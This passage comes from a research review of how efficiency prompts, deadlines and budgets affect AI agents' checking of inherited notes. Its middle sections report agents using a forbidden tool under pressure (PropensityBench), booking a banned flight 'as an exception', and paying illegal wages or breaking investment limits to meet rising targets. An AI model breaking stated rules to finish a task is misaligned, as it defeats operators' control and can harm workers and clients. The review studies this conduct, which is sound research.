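This measure would equal the average amount spent before a run succeeded if a developer could spot every failure immediately and try again with the same chance of success each time. It is clearly better than counting tokens, because an agent that gives up early uses few tokens and achieves nothing. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* makes a similar point about whole tasks, since short tool replies can lead to extra calls.

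By this measure, low effort is the best choice for both models in the table, even though Sonnet 5 solved seven fewer tasks at low effort than at high effort. Its 25 tasks cost about $21 to run at low effort and $44 at high effort, so each additional solved task cost about $3.30. The measure doesn't include the value of a fix, and most companies would pay $3.30 to fix a serious bug.

The omission matters more when nobody notices an error until later. Suppose the supplier agent costs $1 per run if it trusts its notes, and $3 if it also checks the note about vendor B. As before, the note has an 8% chance of being wrong, a check catches 90% of errors, and a missed error costs the company $400. If the company counts every completed order as a success, trusting the notes costs $1 per success and checking costs $3.

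Suppose the company later audits its orders and counts only the correct ones. The figures become $1.09 and $3.02, and trusting the notes still looks almost three times cheaper. The audit changes so little because a wrong order lowers the success rate slightly, while the $400 appears nowhere in the calculation. Adding it gives

total expected cost = E[C] + P(missed error) × L

which comes to $33 for the agent that trusts its notes and $6.20 for the agent that checks. The same paper proposes a controller that would minimise cost while keeping the success rate above a floor, and a floor like that is only as good as the tests behind it. On the ambiguous task, a developer with only the visible tests would have recorded five successes out of five.

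### Agents that talk less

Instructions to be efficient often ask for fewer words rather than fewer steps. A popular add-on called Caveman goes as far as making an agent drop filler words and write in fragments. JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) describes a test of it with Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, at low effort. Over 82 paired tasks, the agent with Caveman scored higher on 8, lower on 10 and the same on 64, a difference that chance could easily produce. It wrote 8.5% fewer tokens.

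*I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* (Cavaglione, 2026) used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model solved 86 of 92 tasks normally and 83 in the terse style, again a difference that could easily be chance. Output fell by 14% in the terse style, and the average number of turns only from 42 to 39.

The savings were small because agents write little prose. Cavaglione found that it made up about 13% of the normal agent's output, and the rest was code and tool calls. The agents seem to have taken the instruction as a request to talk less, and mostly worked as before. Neither test counted how often agents checked something, but a large drop in checking would probably have reduced the number of turns by more than three.

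In one of Cavaglione's tasks, the terse agent made 69 tool calls, compared with 24 for the normal one, because it kept exploring the program after the test had passed. He suggests that an agent told to be terse often uses up the savings by exploring more, but one pair of runs is weak evidence for this. In JetBrains' tests, the same task was extremely expensive for the terse agent in one experiment and for the normal agent in another.

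JetBrains' results also show how small samples can mislead. In its first trial, with ten tasks, the terse agent scored 0.25 on average and the normal agent 0.38, which looked like serious harm. With 86 tasks, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. The failures on the ambiguous specification come from ten runs, so the failure rate could also turn out to be lower with more runs.

### Short answers and accuracy

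Researchers have also studied requests for brevity in ordinary question answering, where the model has no files to open. Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, drew attention to the issue in 2025 with a benchmark called Phare. Giskard benefits when customers worry about unreliable models, which is roughly the reverse of PointFive's commercial interest. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions based on satirical and other unreliable material. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. There was no such plan, but a model might confidently answer "Italy".

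About half of the questions came with a neutral prompt and half with a request to answer briefly or in a few words. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Asking for short answers significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect.

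*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that models failed because a good rebuttal needs more space than a short answer allows. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges accepted any answer in which the model said it knew of no such event, and that takes only a few words. Perhaps a request for a short answer makes a direct answer seem more appropriate than an objection.

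A false premise in a question is a little like a stale note, since both give the model a wrong claim as if it were settled. But the models in Phare could only compare the premise with what they had learned in training. The result therefore bears on whether a hurried model uses that knowledge, not on whether it opens a record to check the claim.

These models are also old, and Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left out models that reason before answering. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and found them no better than other models at resisting false premises in leading questions. He reports no new comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so it is unclear whether the original finding applies to current models.

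Other studies have found that brevity helps. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, limited answers to 50 words on mathematical problems and 10 on reading comprehension, and large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points. However, Hakim tested this on 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. The models always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so almost any change to the prompt could have removed some of the mistakes that led Hakim to choose those problems.

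Weinberger and Hozez had this problem with a prompt that asked agents to compare several approaches. It seemed to raise success on hard tasks by 4.8 percentage points, but the gain fell to 0.4 points when they used one set of runs to decide which tasks were hard and another to measure the gain. Hakim's large gain might also shrink considerably if it were measured this way. Even on the selected problems, brevity did not help large models catch up on questions about a written passage. Hakim's explanation is that those questions require combining information from several sentences, which an agent must also do when it compares a note with its source.

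Longer answers tend to contain a larger share of errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. This is compatible with Phare. A model that has to fill 500 words will include facts it is less likely to get right, so asking for fewer words can improve accuracy when the question is sound. But when the question assumes something false, the model needs to point that out, and asking for brevity seems to make that less likely.

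How researchers measure accuracy can also change which prompt style scores best. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise, neutral and verbose prompts for a system that answers from retrieved documents, and scored how well the documents supported each answer. Concise answers scored 0.823 and verbose ones 0.644. After a statistical adjustment for length, concise answers scored 0.714 and verbose ones 0.824. Whether to make that adjustment is debatable, since the prompts were meant to change length. The neutral prompt scored higher than the concise one both before the adjustment (0.862 to 0.823) and after it (0.791 to 0.714).

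## Experiments with deadlines and stated budgets

Unlike an instruction to be efficient, which prescribes a style of working, a deadline or budget is information about the agent's situation, and the agent has to decide for itself what to give up. If the supplier agent learns that the order must go out within the hour, it has a reason to finish sooner, but it still has to choose whether to skip a third look at vendor A's price list or a first look at vendor B's delivery report.

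Some researchers have put agents under pressure and counted how often the agents broke a rule. Others have stated a budget or a price per step and recorded whether the agents did less work. Neither kind of study involved outdated notes, so both provide only indirect evidence about whether agents check inherited claims.

### A permitted tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All are now well behind the best models. Its 979 scenarios are about cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which covers AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. In each scenario, the agent has a job, such as a security audit, and two simulated tools that could complete it. The system prompt forbids one of the tools and describes the damage it would do.

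The permitted tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in the backend and not in the agent's request. After up to 12 turns, the agent receives a message pressing it to finish and gets up to 12 more turns. This repeats through 12 messages of increasing force, unless the agent uses the prohibited tool, which ends the run.

Each run applies one of six types of pressure. Time pressure has five components: how close the deadline is, what a delay would cost, how urgent the task is, how many extra resources the agent gets, and how often someone monitors its progress. At the mildest level, the deadline is more than six months away and monitoring is monthly. At the harshest, the agent has less than an hour and someone monitors it every second. Messages also come from increasingly senior senders, starting with an automated notification and ending with executives and board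 members. Resource pressure increases in the same way, as the agent's computing power shrinks until it has only one tool call left.

On average, models used the prohibited tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. With time pressure alone, the final figure was 46.4%, ranging from 12.6% for o3 to 81.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase may overstate the effect of pressure, because the 18.6% covers one round and the later figures cover up to 13. An agent unaffected by the messages, with a constant 5% chance of using the tool in each round, would use it in about 49% of scenarios over 13 rounds.

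Sehwag and colleagues also published the share of violations that occurred in each round, which allows a rough calculation of how the chance of a violation changed after the first message. The figures combine all six types of pressure.

| Model | First round, no pressure | Next round, if it had not used the tool yet | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 28% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 11% | 46.1% |
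| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 4% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 34% | 79.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 2% | 15.8% |

Repetition alone can't explain the jump for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its chance of using the tool then stayed between 26% and 29% for three rounds while the messages became more urgent. Claude Sonnet 4's chance barely changed and o4-mini's fell, so much of the increase in their totals may come from having more rounds in which to fail. This calculation could understate the effect of pressure, because the scenarios in which a model was most likely to fail drop out after the first round.

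The agent has usually seen the permitted tool fail by the time the first pressure message arrives, so the jump for Gemini 2.0 Flash could be a response to the message, the failures, or both. Replacing the pressure messages with neutral ones, which the scenario format already supports, would help separate these explanations.

The type of pressure made little difference on average, with results between 42.8% and 49.0% for all six types. If short deadlines had a strong effect of their own, time pressure should have stood out. The two models that used the prohibited tool least show a hint of such an effect. Both used it most often under time pressure and resource shortages: o3 in about 12% of scenarios for each, and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 16% and 17%. However, the types of pressure weren't entirely separate. In a sample run, one message combined a 96-hour deadline with a statement that the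 chance of detecting unauthorised actions had fallen to about 9%.

When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name, with the same warnings, raised the average violation rate from 46.9% to 64.2%. For o4-mini, the new name raised the rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, a much larger effect than 12 rounds of pressure had.

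### Pressure that arises within the task

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) defines "agentic pressure" as the tension that arises when an agent can no longer complete its task within the rules. The pressure builds as options run out, so two agents running the same model can be under different amounts of it. In one of the paper's examples, a time limit or step budget may leave too little room for all the required verification, so the agent has to fail the task or skip some safety checks.

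The main experiment used adapted versions of three existing benchmarks, for travel planning, web browsing and tool use, along with a new medical scenario. In these tasks, the user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one case, a traveller urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules forbade flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent searched for trains, confirmed that none would arrive in time, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the same conflict was presented without the urgent language, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed. This comparison isolates urgency well, but it is a single case.

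Under high pressure, the share of rule checks that GPT-4o passed fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while the share of goals it achieved rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Jiang and Tang count a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it, so GPT-4o seems to have broken more rules in order to achieve more goals. This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because it passed fewer rule checks (46.8%, down from 69.2%) and also achieved fewer goals. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations before acting did not help, as its compliance still fell from 70.9% to 52.9%.

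Jiang and Tang define this kind of pressure as coming from the agent's interaction with its environment rather than from the wording of a prompt, but they acknowledge that their experiment applied it through text such as urgency cues. In an earlier test that came closer to the definition, they extended travel-planning runs beyond 50 steps or made the tools unreliable, without adding urgent language. Agents satisfied fewer constraints in both conditions. But a longer run also gives an agent more to forget, and Jiang and Tang attribute the failures of smaller models mainly to losing track of constraints. Some agents may therefore have forgotten steps, such as opening a record, rather than skipped them to save time, and the two problems need different remedies.

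### Violations without a deadline

Agents also break rules when nobody is hurrying them. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. The source of the pressure varies across their 828 cases. In some, the user asks the agent to break a rule, and in others a third party such as a manager pushes for it. In the rest, the only pressure is a performance target.

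Given only a target, models broke rules in between 10.1% and 29.5% of their actions. The sources of pressure did not rank in the same order for every model. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke rules about as often with only a target as in the other two conditions, or slightly more often, whereas o3-mini did so about half as often. The conditions differed most in cases that limited how much of one asset a portfolio could hold. All eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the limit, but when given only a target for returns, one model exceeded it in 92% of cases and another in 94%.

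Researchers can't attribute a violation to a deadline unless they also do a matching run without the deadline. Ling and colleagues made such a comparison in a second experiment, which lasted 30 periods. One group of agents had a target that rose every ten periods, and the other kept its original target.

| Average violation rate with rising targets | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
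|---|---|---|---|
| Investment limits | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Minimum wage | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |

With fixed targets, no agent ever broke either rule. In the wage scenario, five of the eight models paid illegal wages in the final ten periods, and the other three never did. In a third scenario, about pricing on an online platform, rising targets made no difference for seven of the eight models.

This is good evidence that pressure from a target can cause violations, but the violations began only when agents could no longer reach the target legally. The final wage target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. In PropensityBench, the permitted tool always fails, and the journey to Tokyo can't be completed within the rules either. These experiments show what agents do when they can't both obey the rules and finish the job. The supplier agent is seldom in that position, because it can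 open the delivery report and still place the order a minute later.

These studies also measure rule violations, which are different from skipped checks. An agent that books a forbidden flight knowingly breaks a rule, while one that never opens the delivery report may break no rule and may not know it has missed anything. Skipping a check is at most one way to break a rule, for instance when a procedure requires the check, and the studies' violation rates don't separate it from the other ways.

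### Searching on after the tool has failed

A stated budget would do little harm if it made agents drop their least useful steps first. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents do this when a search tool stops returning useful results.

The agents answered questions that required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs. They had eight actions, including the final answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph that belonged to an unrelated question. In some runs the tool started working again after one to three failures, so giving up on it immediately could also be a mistake. To find out how an agent judged each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the latest result was useful, so the agent itself never saw the question.

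The researchers recorded some models' judgments of a failing tool's results. These models recognised 97% to 100% of the results as useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them when left alone. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right because it could draw on what it remembered. Three small open-weight models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered after five useless results and at most 7% of the time when they continued, so further searching would have been a mistake for them even if it had taken no time or money.

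*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) describes such behaviour more favourably, as "rational continuation under failed retrieval". In its long research tasks, agents kept searching because they lacked the answer, and their queries couldn't have found it at any budget. This is a fair defence of an agent that can't answer from memory, but it doesn't apply to Claude Haiku 4.5, which could have answered 40% of those questions correctly.

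Zhang and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell the agents how many actions they had, warn them that an unanswered question would count as wrong, and add a countdown. The three small models now answered more often, but between 51% and 79% of their answers to questions with a failing tool came on the last action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents used up the extra actions, making roughly twice as many tool calls, but answered no more questions correctly.

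The small models still waited for the last action when a correct answer earned 1 point and each search lost them 0.05. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered almost every question, and its average score after deductions was about 0.15 points higher than with the original prompt. But it answered regardless of whether its searches had been useful. The deduction may not have caused the change in Haiku's behaviour, because the prompt also stated the budget and the researchers did not test Haiku with the budget alone.

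To find out what makes an agent stop, the researchers compared agents at the same step with different histories. Either every result so far was useless, or the latest was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that gives up because the tool seems broken should answer more often in the first case, so the difference in the table (the first case's answer rate minus the second's) should be positive. If an agent's decision to stop depends only on how many steps it has taken, the difference should be about zero. Success is averaged over six patterns of tool failure, one of which is no failure.

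| Model | Success, original prompt | Success, budget stated | Difference, original prompt | Difference, budget stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | −11 points | −18 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | −2 points | −10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | −6 points | −20 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | −7 points | 0 points |

Stating the budget raised the success rates of all four models, probably because fewer runs ended without an answer. But it didn't make any of them more likely to stop after a series of useless results, so success rates alone could easily give the false impression that the agents had become better at dropping pointless searches. For all four models, stopping clearly depended on the results only when the harness forced an answer after five useless ones.

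Larger models were somewhat better. With a stated budget, Qwen3-32B usually answered around the sixth action. Doubling the budget delayed its answer by only one step, though the model made 46% more tool calls for no gain. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the forced-answer rule took effect in a parallel run.

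Some changes had the opposite effect and made agents stop too soon. When the prompt allowed Qwen3-8B to answer from memory, the model did so before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B did the same on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two. These cases resemble a skipped check more than the endless searching does, because the agent stopped just before it would have received evidence it needed. Neither change pressured the agent to hurry, and reasoning mode gave it more time to think.

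### Knowing how much budget is left

An agent can set aside part of a budget for checks only if it can predict how much the rest of the job will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *BAGEN* with five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for facts, repairing software and managing a warehouse. They first let each model work without a budget constraint. They then replayed the run to the same model, one step at a time, and asked how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say that the task was impossible.

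The forecasts were too optimistic. In runs that failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. No model, on any kind of task, gave ranges that contained the true figure more than about half the time. Skill at a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at forecasting how much budget it would need.

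The forecasts contained some useful information. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The models were judging replays of unconstrained runs, so these results don't show how they would behave under a real limit. But this kind of optimism could easily leave an agent with too few steps for its checks. Suppose the supplier agent has 20 steps and expects to spend 14 on quotations and the last six on opening records. If the quotations take 18 steps, it can open only two records, even though it never decided that the other four weren't worth checking. Optimism could also protect checks that come early in the job, because an agent that expects to finish comfortably has no reason to cut them.

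### The amount of work and its direction

A stated budget can change how much work an agent does. The small models in the search experiment roughly doubled their searches when the limit doubled, and larger models adjusted less. There is much less evidence that agents use a budget on the most valuable steps. In Nakayashiki's experiments too, every agent used both of its permitted checks, but few used one on a constraint that was worded as settled.

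In the pressure studies, agents did switch from permitted actions to prohibited ones. But in the clearest results, the permitted way to do the task was unavailable, so the studies provide little evidence about an agent that could make a check and still finish on time. A deadline might still make such an agent skip checks it would otherwise have made. Testing this would require a task in which the correct record is available and opening it takes a step or two, with only the deadline differing between runs.

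If agents use their whole budget, whether they do a check depends on how early it comes in their order of work. Suppose the supplier agent works through eight records in a fixed order. If vendor B's delivery report comes second, the agent will open it with a budget of either eight steps or four, but if it comes seventh, the agent won't reach it with four, even though that check is worth more than all the others. A developer who halves an agent's budget therefore can't assume that the agent will drop the least valuable half of its work.

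## Experiments in which agents choose which inherited memories to check

In Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, the correct record is one step away, and the agent decides whether to open it. The experiments limit how many records an agent may open and don't tell it to hurry. However, they show how agents choose which inherited claims to check more directly than the studies of deadlines and wording do.

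### Six memories and two checks

The agent plans growth experiments for an invented software company. It inherits six one-line memories, each with the day an earlier session wrote it and a link to the archived record behind it. On day 76, the agent reads a short account of the company's problems and a list of five possible responses. It asks to see the records behind up to two memories and states which response it currently intends to choose. The archive then returns two records. By day 79, the problems have become worse, and the agent has to decide without any further checks.

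One memory is about a discount for price-sensitive customers. According to this memory, the discount raised new accounts by 31% and revenue by 18%, but renewals fell by 12 points, so the company should not use it again. Nakayashiki varied three things:

- **The current record.** In half of the episodes, a newer record from day 68 has withdrawn the finding about renewals and approved the discount. In the other half, the original record still stands. The memory is worded identically in both cases.
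- **The prohibition.** Half of the episodes use the memory as described. In the rest, neutral remarks replace the bad result and the prohibition.
- **The choice of records.** Some agents receive the two records they asked for. For others, the archive returns the discount record and only one of the agent's own choices. A control group receives a random other record and one of its own choices.

One check is enough to find the correction, because the archive returns the newer record together with the old one. Nakayashiki ran 25 episodes of each combination with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models, for a total of 1,800. A script counts a decision as correct if it matches the current record, so the scoring doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

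### One episode

Nakayashiki published two complete episodes, both with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first, the model read that a competitor had launched cheap entry pricing, that fewer new users were becoming active, and that fewer were completing setup (onboarding). It decided to send users more in-product messages. It then asked for the records behind two memories, one about such messages and one about shorter onboarding, to confirm that the two measures would work together.

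Haiku also explained that it had rejected the discount because of the damage to renewals described in the discount memory. It had therefore relied on three memories, but it used both checks on the two that favoured its plan.

In this episode, the archive swapped one of the two records Haiku asked for with the old discount record, which came with a notice that a newer one had replaced it. According to the newer record, the apparent loss of customers was due to an error in the original analysis, and the discount was approved as a response to price competition. On day 79, after the competitor had cut its prices again, Haiku chose the discount as a small test and cited the correction. The two records it asked for would have given it no new information about the discount.

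The second episode uses a scenario much like the vendor B case. A purchasing agent inherits a memory that a cheap vendor missed its delivery targets in three of four quarters and should not be the only supplier for an important production line. A newer record shows that 96% and 97% of the vendor's deliveries were on time in the last two quarters, and it lifts the restriction. This time Haiku chose to check the memory, found the correction and switched to the cheap vendor.

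### What the missed check cost

Agents asked for the discount memory's record in 20.1% of episodes when the memory contained the prohibition and in 66.9% when it did not. Choosing two of the six memories at random would give 33.3%, so agents checked this memory less often than chance with the prohibition and about twice as often as chance without it. A second run with new wording produced similar figures, 23.1% and 72.9%.

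When the prohibition was out of date and agents received the records they asked for, they followed the stale memory in 77.3% of decisions in the first run and 74.7% in both the second run and the purchasing scenario. In the table, a "redirected check" means that the archive returned the critical record in place of one the agent chose.

| Run (stale prohibition) | Correct with the agent's own two checks | Correct with one check redirected |
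|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Purchasing, original text | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Purchasing, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Repeat with groups run in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten further models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

Nearly all the errors came from agents not opening the record. In the first four runs in the table, agents using their own checks decided correctly in 142 of the 145 episodes in which they checked the critical memory, and in 4 of the 455 in which they did not.

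The correction was unusually easy to act on, though, because the archive labelled the old record as replaced and the new record included an explicit statement that the earlier restriction no longer applied. Agents might well miss more corrections in a less tidy archive, given that Wang and colleagues cite a best score of 55.2% on the benchmark in *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

Two control conditions help explain the improvement. In the repeat with mixed order, some agents received a random record they had not requested. They decided correctly in 35 of 150 episodes, not far above the 24 when agents chose their own records, so an unexpected record was not enough to produce the improvement. When the prohibition was still valid, showing agents the record behind it changed their decisions by no more than two percentage points in any of the first five runs.

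Redirecting a check is not a practical remedy, because it relied on Nakayashiki knowing in advance which memory was stale. It did no harm in these runs because the other five memories were always sound. In a real store, moving a check from one memory to another might leave an error in the first undetected.

The agents' own choices may also have been reasonable. In the first run, they decided correctly in 149 of the 150 episodes in which the prohibition still held. If such prohibitions were stale 8% of the time, an agent that behaved this way would make the right decision about 93% of the time, and redirecting one check would raise that by about six percentage points. Nakayashiki doesn't claim that the agents chose badly on average.

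A mistake in the purchasing scenario gave some evidence about how a deadline affects agents' decisions, but not about whether it reduces checking, because the agents learned of the deadline after they had chosen their checks. The original text said the agent's supply contract would end in three days, although earlier text implied 11 days and switching to the cheap vendor took six weeks. Of the 150 agents with a redirected check, 20 did not switch, and 17 of those mentioned the deadline. Nakayashiki then changed the text to 11 days and added that the existing supplier could continue month to month, after which only 4 of 150 declined to switch. The shorter deadline seems to have made some agents more cautious, for a sensible reason.

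### Ten further models

The first six models came from only two companies. Nakayashiki repeated the discount scenario with ten others, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. Redirecting a check improved the decisions of all ten, raising the average share of correct decisions from 37% to 99%.

The models differed widely in how often they checked the stale prohibition themselves. gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3 never checked it in 25 episodes each, while Gemini 3.7 Flash checked it in 68% of episodes and Grok 4.6 in 88%. The average was 32.4%, almost exactly the rate that random choice would give. The first six models' tendency to check prohibitions less often than chance is therefore not a general property of language models. A store of inherited notes that is risky for one model could be fairly safe for another.

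The same model can behave very differently in two similar tasks. Haiku 4.5 never asked for the critical record in the first run's episodes with a stale prohibition, but always asked for it in the corrected purchasing scenario. Sonnet 5 missed the record in 24% of such episodes in the first run and in 64% in the later repeat of the same scenario. Nakayashiki could not tell whether the provider had changed the model in between.

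Llama 4 Maverick was a different kind of exception, because when it had not opened the record, it chose the prohibited discount about half the time, whether or not the prohibition still held. Some of its decisions were therefore correct only because the prohibition it violated was out of date. If the experiment had tested only stale prohibitions, these decisions would have looked like good judgment.

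### From one check to four

An efficiency directive would matter most if it reduced how many checks an agent made. No experiment has measured whether it does so with stale memories, but Nakayashiki directly varied how many checks agents could make. In the discount scenario, the six original models could open one, two, three or four of the six records.

| Checks allowed | Prohibition checked | Random choice | Ratio | Gain in correct decisions from redirecting a check |
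|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | 0.32 | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 0.51 | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 0.83 | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 10.7 points |

This is the closest the evidence comes to a dose-response curve for pressure on checking. Agents gave the prohibition a low priority but didn't avoid it altogether, since they opened its record more often than chance would predict when they had four checks. If each agent worked down a fixed order of preference, the prohibition would have come fourth in about 47% of episodes and first or second in 17%.

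Reducing the number of checks from four to two cut checks of the prohibition, the one that mattered, by about four fifths. If agents had chosen what to check at random, checks of the prohibition would have fallen by only half. The experiment measures an example of the problem with doing work in a fixed order.

The fall occurs at very different points for different models, which the averages don't show. With four, three and two checks, Sonnet 5 checked the prohibition in 100%, 94% and 50% of episodes, and Opus 5 did so in 92%, 14% and 0%. Losing one check out of four would hardly have affected Sonnet 5 in this task, but it nearly stopped Opus 5 from finding the correction.

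This curve comes from a single store of six memories, so other stores would probably give different percentages. Four checks for six memories is also a generous allowance. An agent with two hundred inherited notes and four checks would probably be closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

### Checks that follow the plan

In an earlier paper, *Verification Allocation in Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki studied how agents choose which memories to check. Agents assigned a plan concentrated their checks on the memories behind it. Agents also neglected to check stated constraints, but every constraint was true, so the paper could not show whether these habits did any harm.

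In one study from *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, every prompt described the same two plans, and a single character indicated which was active. The agents had only one check, and changing that character shifted their choice of which memory to check by 78 percentage points, and by 82 points when Nakayashiki repeated the study.

This could explain why agents neglect prohibitions. A prohibition removes an option from consideration, so the agent's plan does not depend on that option and the agent sees little reason to look into it. In the main experiments, no agent with a stale prohibition initially intended to choose the prohibited action. Removing the prohibition makes the option attractive again, which gives the agent a reason to check it. Nakayashiki considers the behaviour consistent with this kind of search but does not claim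 to have found the cause.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. In a classic experiment from 1960, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a "yes". The rule was actually any three increasing numbers, so such tests kept getting a "yes" without exposing the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 5 would have exposed it, because that set also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the suspected rule.

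Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game with up to 45 turns. They tested 11 configurations, some of which were the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. With the standard prompt, all 11 proposed more examples that fitted their current guess than examples that contradicted it. Configurations that tried more examples that contradicted their guess tended to discover the rule more often.

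Jhaveri and colleagues then tested two prompts based on methods that help people with this task. One told the model to construct an example that was opposite to the last one in some respect. The other asked it to look for two complementary rules at once. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, figures that match the averages for the six configurations that reasoned before answering. Across the other five, success averaged 19% with the standard prompt, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt. Instructions to look for contrary evidence may therefore help much less when a model can do little reasoning before it answers.

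But more reasoning alone did not remove the bias. Turning on reasoning mode in three Qwen3 models made them more successful, but they tried fewer contradictory examples for every confirming one. If this carried over to inherited memories, a higher effort setting could improve an agent's decisions without improving its choice of which records to open.

Checking the claims behind one's own plan isn't always a bias. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that testing a case that fits the current guess can still disprove the guess if the true rule is narrower. Similarly, a company about to shorten its onboarding has good reason to confirm that shorter onboarding works. The agent goes wrong if it checks only the claims that its plan relies on, because wrongly excluding an option can also be expensive, as with vendor B.

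### A date and a sentence

The simplest way to redirect checks might be to show agents which records have changed. Nakayashiki tried this in 600 episodes in which three of the six memories had a newer record. Only one of the two groups of agents saw the date of each memory's latest record. Agents could again make two checks.

Showing agents the dates didn't help. When the prohibition was stale, 15.3% of agents who saw the dates checked it, compared with 19.3% of agents who didn't see them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 11.3 points to a rise of 3.3, so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

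Agents did react to the dates. The share that checked the oldest memory, about simplifying the signup form, rose from 61.3% to 77.3%, but the newer record for that memory only confirmed it. Agents could tell from a date that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered. The test may also have slightly understated the effect of the dates, because the prompt said the archive would return the "original experiment record". An agent that took this literally would not have expected to see the newer one.

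A single sentence worked much better. It told agents to "prefer inherited memories that state a limit or prohibition" on one of the possible responses. Nakayashiki tested it with a store in which three memories contained a constraint and only the discount memory was stale. The sentence did not identify the stale memory. The table shows how often agents used their only check on that memory.

| Addition to the prompt | Stale memory checked |
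|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| Dates of the latest records | 2.7% |
| Instruction to prefer the oldest memories | 0.3% |
| Instruction to prefer memories that state a limit | 43.7% |
| Dates, and an instruction to prefer limits with a newer record | 98.7% |

With two checks, the sentence about limits raised the share of agents that checked the stale memory from 10.0% to 99.7%. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150, slightly more than the 149 that Nakayashiki obtained by redirecting a check. When the prohibition was still valid, the sentence did no detectable harm. The instruction about old memories had the same form but no effect, so agents were responding to the rule's content and not just to the presence of a rule.

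The results with one check make it unlikely that the sentence changed the decision directly, for example by making agents more suspicious of prohibitions. When the prompt included the sentence and the prohibition was stale, agents decided correctly in all 66 episodes in which they had checked the memory, but in only 2 of the 84 in which they had not.

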